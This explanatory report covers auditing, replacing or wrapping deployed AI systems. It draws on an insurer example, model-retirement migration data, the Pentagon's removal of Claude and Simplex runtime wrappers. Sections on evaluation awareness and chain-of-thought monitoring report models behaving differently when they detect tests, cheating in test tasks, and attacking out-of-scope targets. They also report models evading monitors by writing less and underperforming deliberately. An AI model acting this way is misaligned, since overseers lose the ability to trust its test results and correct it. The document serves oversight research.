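# Replacing or wrapping deployed AI systems whose behaviour is hard to audit

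## What makes a deployed AI system hard to audit, and what can be done with it

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence for many routine tasks, such as sorting insurance claims, scoring loan applicants, answering customers and writing code. Some of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. An organisation usually rents such a model from a vendor and reaches it over an interface. Other systems use older scoring models that turn a few dozen facts about a person or transaction into a number. A *deployed system* is a model in use together with the software, prompts (the written instructions the model receives), data and people around it, and a fault can occur in any of these parts.

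An *audit* is a systematic check of such a system's behaviour, and where possible the reasons for it, against stated requirements. Casper, Kolt and colleagues use the word in much the same sense in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and note that in January 2024 the field had no widely adopted norms for conducting audits.

Suppose an insurer has bought a system from a vendor to handle 10,000 claims a month. The system reads each claim and the policy, then pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to a member of staff. The insurer sees every decision, but it has no copy of the model and does not know what the vendor trained it on.

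### Access to outputs, weights and training records

That insurer has *black-box* access, which means it can only send inputs and read outputs. With *white-box* access, an auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, set during training) and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and can train it further to see what changes. Partial white-box access is called *grey-box* access. Casper and colleagues add *outside-the-box* access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the vendor's own test results.

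They argue against relying on outputs, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and failures on other inputs stay hidden. The plainest example is a backdoor, where training has tied some behaviour to a rare trigger. Outputs also don't show what each part of a system contributed. If an outer filter stops a bad answer, the auditor sees a refusal and cannot tell what the model would have produced without the filter. And a developer who knows the test cases can patch the answers to those cases without fixing the flaw.

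An auditor with white-box access can calculate which change to an input pushes the model towards a bad output, while a black-box auditor has to search by trial and error. Training the model further can also bring out capabilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. But the weights are billions of numbers, none of which can be read as a rule such as "refuse water damage reported after thirty days", and the tools that connect internal values to recognisable concepts give only partial evidence. Older scoring models can have the opposite problem, where the points table would fit on one page but the vendor keeps it as a trade secret.

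*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, which lets auditors test a system's outputs without seeing its internals, as the minimum for an informative audit. Output tests work on any type of model, are easy to repeat and carry fewer of the risks that come with handing over the internals. Casper and colleagues also want output tests, but they want deeper access as well where the stakes justify closer scrutiny.

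Vendors decide how much of this anyone gets. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that the most informative evidence about frontier models comes from real usage, and that often only the laboratories hold this evidence because users' conversations are private. Outsiders are beginning to get some access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week arrangement in which staff from Transluce, an outside assessor, work on site and review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. An insurer can read what they publish, but will learn little from it about how a model handles water damage claims.

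### What a sample of decisions can establish

Suppose the insurer, working only from the system's outputs, draws 3,000 past decisions at random and has experts re-examine each one. They find 30 serious errors, a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.4%. The insurer should therefore expect roughly 70 to 140 seriously wrong decisions a month, an estimate reliable enough to work out what the errors cost.

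The same sample supports a much weaker conclusion about a kind of failure that it never contained. Imagine that some rare combination of policy wording and claim history makes the system pay a claim that the policy excludes. Let *p* be the share of claims on which this happens. The chance that 3,000 randomly drawn claims include no such case is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The largest *p* that still fits a clean sample, at the 95% level, is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

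(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up, and the shortcut is called the rule of three. Since 0.1% of 10,000 claims is 10, the insurer still cannot rule out up to 10 such failures a month after 3,000 expert reviews that find none. Lowering the bound to one a month would take about 30,000 clean reviews, which is all of its claims for three months.

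Even this bound rests on the generous assumptions that the experts recognise the failure when they see it and that it occurs at a steady rate. A fault triggered only by storm claims could be absent from a spring sample and then recur throughout one week in November.

Vendors with far larger test budgets also cannot rule out kinds of failure they have not tested for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model in September, describes a test in which researchers planted an unauthorised shortcut inside extremely hard hacking exercises. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns in the card that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. In another test described in the card, the UK AI Security Institute,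 a government body, put Astra into simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.

### Varying answers and unannounced updates

The insurer's 1% figure goes out of date sooner than a similar figure for ordinary software would. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that a language model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and that small changes of wording can alter the answer a good deal. Each decision the experts reviewed was therefore only one of those the system could have made, and a claim it refused one day might have been approved the next. Older scoring models mostly avoid this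 problem, since the same facts produce the same score.

Updates are a bigger obstacle to auditing. Badagi and colleagues explain that a system can pass its tests today and fail them tomorrow, without any change to the customer's code, because the provider quietly changed the underlying model. According to a footnote in OpenAI's card, its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. One product name can therefore cover several models over time. If the vendor swaps versions the week after the review, the insurer's 3,000 careful judgements apply to a system that no longer handles its claims. Badagi and colleagues conclude that tests of such systems reduce risk but cannot prove correctness, and that they must run continuously. That conclusion serves a consultancy's commercial interests, but it also follows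 from the provider's ability to change the model without the customer knowing.

### Models that recognise a test

Vendors' safety tests are becoming less useful for covering what an organisation cannot check itself, because models increasingly detect signs of a test and can behave differently when they do. Researchers call this ability to detect tests *evaluation awareness*. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports an early measurement from 2025, in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

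The figures for 2026 models come from graders searching the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, such remarks appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Given those rates and a test window of three days, Apollo did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way. Switching vendors would not obviously avoid this problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports significantly more of these remarks from Sonnet 5 than from its earlier models, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

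*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents heed warnings with how they behaved at similar moments in real use. All six did worse in the test, although one would expect a model to behave better when its reasoning mentions a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Telling the agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but the results did change with the purpose it inferred for the test. The success rate was 61.3% when the reasoning correctly identified the aim as respect for warnings, and 22.8% when it settled on resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models from one company are a small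 sample.

A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

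A customer such as the insurer does not know whether a model behaves better or worse under test than in use, so it cannot tell whether to mark the vendor's scores down or up. Vendors do not always help it find out. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its Mythos 5.2 model, and complains that the company gives little or no estimate of which way those choices went. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* held in 2024 that output tests are guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice, but that guarantee no longer holds for current language models.

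This problem is smaller in tests built from real records. In the replay of coding tasks, OpenAI kept the earlier part of a real session fixed and had the new model produce the next step. A judge model was asked to pick the real version from each pair and chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The insurer can build a similar test from its own archive of claims without the vendor's help.

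### How far written reasoning can be relied on

Many current models write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading these steps seemed to offer auditors a way to learn why a system behaves as it does, but it was never guaranteed to work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called the method valuable but "fragile".

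OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Mentioning a monitor in the prompt could make the model write much less, which was sometimes enough for it to escape detection. When instructed to, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. Astra can also do far more than its predecessor without writing out any steps, and when a model does this, an auditor can examine only its actions. Actions are usually enough to expose gross destruction, but it is hard to tell from them whether a model underperformed deliberately or made an honest mistake.

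Most of the evasion appeared when testers told the model to evade, and OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. Astra also broke fewer restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's other tests. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch acknowledges that auditors will need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that when graders come largely from the same model family as the model under test, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The insurer should treat the explanation attached to a refused claim as another output to check against the file.

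### Keep, wrap, replace or retire

An organisation in this position has four options, and they differ in what it has to know.

To *keep* the system as it is, the insurer needs the most knowledge about it: the error rate, the consequences of an error, a way to detect when the vendor has changed the model, and the date when the vendor will switch it off. It also has to decide whether it can accept failures it has never seen. Ten wrongly refused claims for urgent surgery a month are much more serious than ten wrongly paid windscreen claims, but the sampling bound is the same for both.

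*Wrapping* the system means leaving it unchanged and putting something around it that limits, checks or corrects what it does. A wrapper may be a gate, which allows or blocks actions by fixed rules, or a monitor, which judges each case and flags what looks wrong. The insurer has to know which outcomes it cannot accept and control the point at which a decision becomes an action, but it can know much less about the model. If a gate holds every payment above £5,000 for a member of staff to review, 10 wrong payments a month that staff do not see can cost at most £50,000, whatever caused them. The gate does not catch wrongful refusals, so they need a different check.

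To *replace* the system, the insurer must know the requirements, which behaviours of the old system its staff have come to depend on, and how to tell whether the new one is no worse. It also needs a reason to believe that the new system will be easier to audit. Swapping one rented language model for another may change the error rate without changing the insurer's access to the model.

*Retiring* the system means no longer using it and not replacing it with another of the same kind. This requires the least knowledge of the model but the most knowledge of the organisation, because somebody has to take over deciding 10,000 claims a month, and every report, database and downstream process that uses the old decisions has to be found.

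The options can be combined over time and across types of case. The insurer could put the payment gate in place this week, build a replacement while the gate is in use, keep the old system for windscreen claims and stop using it for injury claims.

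## How organisations come to depend on a system

An organisation that has used a system for a year or two is less free to choose whether to keep, wrap, replace or retire it than it was on the first day. By then programmers have fitted code and prompts to one model, and other departments may use its outputs without having told anyone. Staff have lost practice at the work the system took over. In some settings only one product has the security approvals needed for the job. The insurer could face any of these problems, and would probably discover most of them when it tried to stop using the system.

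### Code and prompts fitted to one model

The insurer's software sends each claim to the model with a prompt several pages long. Staff have edited that prompt for months, adding a sentence whenever the model misread a clause. The software also expects answers in a fixed layout and pays claims automatically when the model's confidence score is above a certain level. A different model may follow the same sentences differently or score its confidence on another scale, so the insurer would have to redo this work, including corrections whose purpose nobody remembers.

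The vendor of a rented AI model decides when to retire it. The vendor announces that the model will be retired (*deprecation*), and on the *shutdown* date it becomes unavailable to every customer because it runs on the vendor's computers. By contrast, a company that has a copy of an old software library can keep using it.

Vendors differ in how much warning they give customers before retiring a model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compiles the rules from their deprecation pages. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models and publishes dates before which it will not retire active ones. Google gives an earliest possible shutdown date for its generally available Gemini models and at least two weeks' notice for previews.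 According to trackers that Kim cites, models now last 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. The largest retirement notice so far covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and several later models, all of which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

Google plans to reroute Gemini 2.5 requests automatically from 1 December 2026. A customer who has done nothing would then keep getting answers, but from a different model, much as after an unannounced update. If the requests failed with an error instead, the insurer would at least know that its model was gone.

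### What customers do when a model shuts down

Kim also measured how customers react to these notices, using GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. Each recorded change to a project there, called a *commit*, has a short message describing it. Kim searched for messages that combined a retired model's name with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated", and found 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026, in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

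Of these 3,933 commits, 72% came after the shutdown date. This raw figure is unreliable because a keyword search also picks up changes that only mention a model. Two graduate researchers in Kim's group independently read a sample of 300 commits, and both judged that only 62% were real migrations. False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so the raw count understates how late customers migrated.

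Kim corrected for this by weighting each commit by the share of real migrations in its group. For example, with invented rates of 40% for early commits and 71% for late ones, the 28 early commits in every 100 would count as about 11 and the 72 late ones as about 51. The late share would then be 51 out of 62, or 82%. Kim's actual estimate, which uses separate rates for each vendor, is also 82%, with a 95% interval of 79 to 84%.

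Kim's abstract equates migrating after shutdown with migrating after the application had started to fail, which goes further than the data. The two readers classed 40% of the real migrations after shutdown as repairs to a running product, 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned, and 14% as tidying of model lists. On those figures, roughly a third of all migrations (40% of 82%) were repairs made after a shutdown, which is still a lot of broken software. Some of the others may have been repairs with terse messages, and some may belong to applications that nobody was using at the time. Only 27% of the late migrations came within a month of shutdown, and 55% came within three months.

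Some of the failures were hard to see. In 8% of the real migrations, the software caught the error and showed something that looked normal instead, such as an empty result or an apologetic chat message. One breed-identification app always returned "Golden Retriever". If the insurer's software sends staff every claim that gets no answer, the only sign of a shutdown might be a busier claims desk.

Migration tended to happen earlier when notice was longer. After the correction, 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's retired models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. The share was 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, which the company closed after a year's notice. Kim's estimates imply that each doubling of the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by 61 to 65%.

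That estimate probably depends heavily on the Assistants API. Leaving Google aside, every retirement with less than four months' notice for which Kim reports a late share was Anthropic's, and every one with about six months or more was OpenAI's, so it is hard to separate the effect of notice from other differences between the two companies' customers. The late share averages 89% across the six Anthropic retirements, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and still averages 77% across the five OpenAI retirements with 179 to 234 days. For one of those five, the preview of GPT-4 with vision, it was 97%. Moving off the Assistants API also means rewriting code and not just changing a name, and Kim acknowledges that this may itself have pushed people to plan. A year's notice may well help, but the case for six months over two is weaker than the headline suggests.

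A firm shutdown date also seems to affect when programmers migrate. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, programmers made migration commits at 25 times the earlier weekly rate. Google postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and programmers moved off it at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February through July, with no rush at either date. Kim cannot tell whether this was because Google switched the model off gradually or because fewer projects depended on it.

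### How much work a migration takes

In 94% of the migrations programmers edited source code, and not only a settings or documentation file. Kim takes this to mean that they had written the model's name directly into the program. In 26% of cases the change touched three or more files. The amount of work depended heavily on what the application did with the model:

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) | Made after shutdown |
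|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieval from documents | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

A fine-tuned model is one the customer has had trained further on its own examples, and the customer loses that training along with the old model. Only 62 cases involve a fine-tuned model, so the figure of 693 lines is rough. In the smaller set that the two readers checked by hand, the three heavier types changed 8 or 9 files and added 224 to 411 lines. The shares in the last column do not include the correction.

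Adding six lines takes an afternoon at most, so the code does little to keep a simple application on its current model. The line count leaves out the work of checking whether the new model behaves acceptably. Few projects seem to have done that work, since 4.5% of the commit messages mention a test suite of any kind. The insurer could change the model's name in two files and have its claims system running again by the evening without knowing which claims it now decides differently.

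A common precaution is to send all requests through one shared piece of code, an *abstraction layer*, so that a programmer can change the model in one place. Only 3% of migrations took place in projects that already had one, and 70% of those were late. Experience did not seem to help much either. Among 85 projects that had faced two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although fixes for later retirements came sooner after shutdown.

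Few projects changed vendor. Of the 2,236 commits that named the new model, 8% moved to a different company, and a further 16% added a second vendor alongside the first. Lock-in may explain some of this, but the programmers may also have been content with the successor their vendor offered, and commits don't record reasons or costs.

Kim covers only public projects. A large company's private systems may be better planned, but they may also have far more to change. Kim's data also leave out projects that switched models without naming the old one and projects whose owners abandoned them. GitHub's limits on search results cut off the busiest periods, and a project that stopped using a model in time but cleaned up its code later counts as late.

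### Outputs that other systems use

Some dependencies are harder to find. The Google paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls systems *undeclared consumers* if they use a model's outputs without its operators' knowledge.

Suppose the insurer's claims system writes its confidence score into a shared database next to each decision. An analyst in the fraud team notices that low scores often go with staged accidents, and builds a weekly report of low-scoring claims. The finance department uses the share of refused claims to estimate next quarter's payouts. Neither asked the claims team, since anyone in the company can read the table. The claims team then switches to a model that gives higher scores on all claims. The fraud report now lists almost no claims, but tests of the claims system would not reveal the problem, because that system is working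 well.

Sculley and colleagues warned that arrangements like this can also feed back into the model. If the fraud team's report leads the insurer to drop certain customers, those customers' claims no longer appear in the records that may later be used to train or test a replacement. They recommended restricting access to outputs, or requiring an agreement from anyone who wants to use them. This works best if it is done from the start. An organisation that begins two years in has to search its access logs and ask around, and will probably miss some users.

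Language models make the search harder because their output is ordinary text and code, which people copy into emails, briefings and other programs. When the US Department of Defense decided in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, it ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on the models, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Some contractors' products called Claude directly. Others were developed using Claude to varying degrees, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records. A program that Claude helped to write will still run without Claude, but its owners may find it harder to maintain.

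### Skills that fade

Staff who no longer do a task may get worse at it. The most discussed evidence is a medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the software's help. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

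The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes the drop more worrying, but it is hard to see how people with that much experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have been paying less attention because they had grown used to the software's help. Critics also pointed to the workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with the software. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations. The cause may not matter much to a hospital whose software fails one morning, but it affects the remedy, since attention could return within days and lost skill might need months of practice.

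The insurer is in one way worse off than the hospitals, because its staff no longer decide routine claims. They see only the claims that the system passes to them, so after two years a new employee may never have decided a simple windscreen claim. If the insurer then wants to retire the system, or even pause it for a week, it may not have enough people who can do the work. Experienced users also learn which of a model's answers need a second look, and that knowledge is of little use with another model.

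### Contracts and certification

Official approvals are harder to plan around than a contract's end date, which both sides know, because a replacement may need its own approval before anyone can try it on real work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support Top Secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025 Claude received the highest federal cloud-security certifications for unclassified work, and a month later the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

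The Pentagon came to depend on one supplier through approvals that each made sense on their own. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings until early 2026. Anybody who wanted a language model for classified work used Claude and built on it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, admitted on the All-In podcast, Ma's source, that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded", partly because it sent its own engineers to work with the department when rivals were less interested in such customers.

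Approvals also make a system slower to replace. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on the classified networks, told the magazine that swapping the model itself was simple. The delay comes from everything built around the model and from the security reviews that its replacement has to pass.

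### The dispute that led the Pentagon to remove Claude

The Pentagon removed Claude because of a dispute over terms of use, not because it had failed an audit. Anthropic's usage policy for the military barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), published by The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, first took up the case in April, it described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the government's action.

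The Pentagon argued that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Michael said he became alarmed in January 2026, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning that the software might refuse to work during the next operation. He also said a rogue developer could "poison the model".

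Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Anthropic also had no way to enforce its two limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they were purely contractual, and the company had no access to the model once the government had deployed it. Michael's worry about refusals still had some basis. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

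On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label typically reserved for companies from hostile countries, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military kept using Claude in that war. Anthropic complained in court that the government was banning its own contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

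The courts have since disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon may choose any vendor it likes. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 under a different law, holding that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

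### Forecasts and results of the removal

In March, Michael told a defence conference that the disruption would be "minimal" because the leading models' workflows were so similar. He was "pretty confident" of meeting the deadline, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off Claude in the Iran operations, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports.

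Others expected replacement to be much harder. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Two people familiar with Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform the Pentagon uses to organise its intelligence, said many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude's coding tool. One expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. An official said staff were already doing some data searches by hand in Excel.

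Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September, including all of the Maven work, which had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it repeated this to MeriTalk.

The BBC's sources, who include former officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, gave a different account of the last few months. They said the department was still using Claude the week before the announcement, for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran. Several said this use ran through Maven. Nobody gives a date for Maven's last request to Claude, so Palantir may have moved the main functions off Claude while some users still reached it through the platform.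 Otherwise, Michael's account is wrong or the sources' knowledge was out of date. His 90% figure is also hard to check, because he did not say whether he meant programs, users or requests.

All of these people had something to gain from their forecasts. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and needed the deadline to look realistic. Saunders works in a business that helps the military adopt such tools, and a long, expensive certification supports the case for his services. Several of the unnamed staff and contractors had built their work on Claude and did not want to lose it. Opinions of the replacements divide in much the same way. One contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, but neither he nor the contractor offered measurements.

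The dates are better evidence. The removal took just over seven months, although the order allowed six. That is much less than 12 to 18 months for the department as a whole, though single systems may have needed longer approvals that nobody has reported. OpenAI's models were in use within weeks, so the approval process could evidently move much faster than usual when the Defense Secretary wanted it to. An ordinary agency or company could not count on such fast approval.

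The seven months also reflect more than technical difficulty. Kahn told the BBC that the delay shows these tools are "not just plug and play". She is probably right, but some of the delay was deliberate. Reuters found staff who were slowing down the replacement because they were still building workflows on Claude, and a chief information officer at one federal agency who was stalling in the hope of a settlement. The replacement also took place during a war. None of the reports includes the cost of the work or the number of errors made during the change, the two figures another organisation would most want.

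Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic, and the Pentagon now has several vendors with access to classified networks. This solves the approval problem but does less for the prompts and workflows, which people will again fit to the model they use most. Kim reports late migrations even in projects with an abstraction layer, which suggests that being able to switch models does not make people ready to do it.

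Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Pentagon's replacements for Claude are easier to inspect than Claude was. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

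## Wrappers that limit what a system can do

An organisation that can neither inspect a system nor stop using it quickly can still limit what the system does. The insurer could let its model propose payments but have a short program, which its staff can read and test, release the money. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this separating capability from authority. The paper is about vehicles and drones, and most of the theory comes from that field, where engineers have long had to run machines with controllers they could not prove safe.

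### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers proposed in the 1990s for upgrading controllers on equipment that had to keep running. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) set out the general idea. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

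Sorting a list is the simplest case. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody has proved correct and a slow one with a proof. It runs the fast program and checks that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the check fails, it runs the slow program instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

That check is easy because a badly sorted list does no harm until somebody uses it. A bad command to a moving machine does harm at once. A Simplex system for a machine therefore has an unverified main controller that performs well, a simple *fallback* controller that engineers have verified, and a runtime check that chooses between them. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

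1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The check reads the sensors and predicts the state the machine would be in after that command.
3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. If it could not, the fallback takes over.
5. The main controller regains control once the machine is well inside the safe region.

The guarantee depends on step 3. A rover driving at 3 metres a second towards a wall one metre away may already be unable to stop, so the check must admit only states from which the fallback can still keep the machine within its safe limits. The check must also account for where the machine will be one step ahead, because a rover that runs it ten times a second travels 30 centimetres between checks.

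Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. If the machine starts in *R*, every command the check admits keeps it in *R*. When the check rejects a command, the machine is still in *R*, so the fallback can take over safely. This proof does not depend on how the main controller works.

The fallback can be much simpler than the main controller because it only has to keep the machine safe. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed as examples.

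### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe two such systems that they built. One balances a pendulum upright at the end of a rotating arm. Its main controller is a neural network with 769 parameters, and its fallback is a standard textbook controller. The researchers worked out a region around the balance point from which the fallback can recover, and an index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the region. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network when it falls below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, the two controllers could alternate rapidly and make the pendulum unstable.

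Calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds. The slowest complete cycle, including the network's output, took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. With so little time to spare, the system also has to handle late outputs, and it switches to the fallback if no new command arrives.

After a hard push, the fallback took over, steadied the pendulum and returned control to the network. But Nesti and colleagues left out the look-ahead in step 2 because the hardware could not run it fast enough. They report that this never caused a failure in their experiments. They also sampled states at the edge of the region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered from every state they tested. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

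Their rover drives itself along a 20-metre corridor and measures distances with a laser scanner ten times a second. As it approaches an obstacle, the safety program limits its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stops it until a person allows it to continue. The researchers drove it at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the program issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The program slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

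These demonstrations show that the design works on real hardware at the required speed, but the researchers did not measure how often either machine would fail over months of use.

### Fallbacks without a proof

Simplex lets engineers treat the main controller as a black box, but requires them to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. This rules out many fallback controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks made while the machine is running, so both controllers can be black boxes.

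One kind of wrapper keeps a checked escape plan in reserve. Before accepting a command, the wrapper simulates it followed by the fallback's planned response, and accepts it only if the whole sequence is safe and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain. Otherwise the machine follows the escape plan from the previous step. The fallback can sometimes produce a bad plan without making the machine unsafe, because a plan that fails the check never replaces one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove their architecture safe and apply it to teams of robots and groups of F-16 aircraft, where neural networks avoid collisions even though they occasionally issue unsafe commands.

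This approach needs a reliable way to predict what a command will do. Physics provides one for an aircraft, but the insurer has no equations for what happens to a claimant after a refusal, so only the simpler parts of the design apply in an office.

### Permissions, caps and approvals in an office

For the insurer, the check is a gate in the payment software, and the fallback is a staff member who decides the claim. A state is recoverable if staff can still correct a mistake at an acceptable cost.

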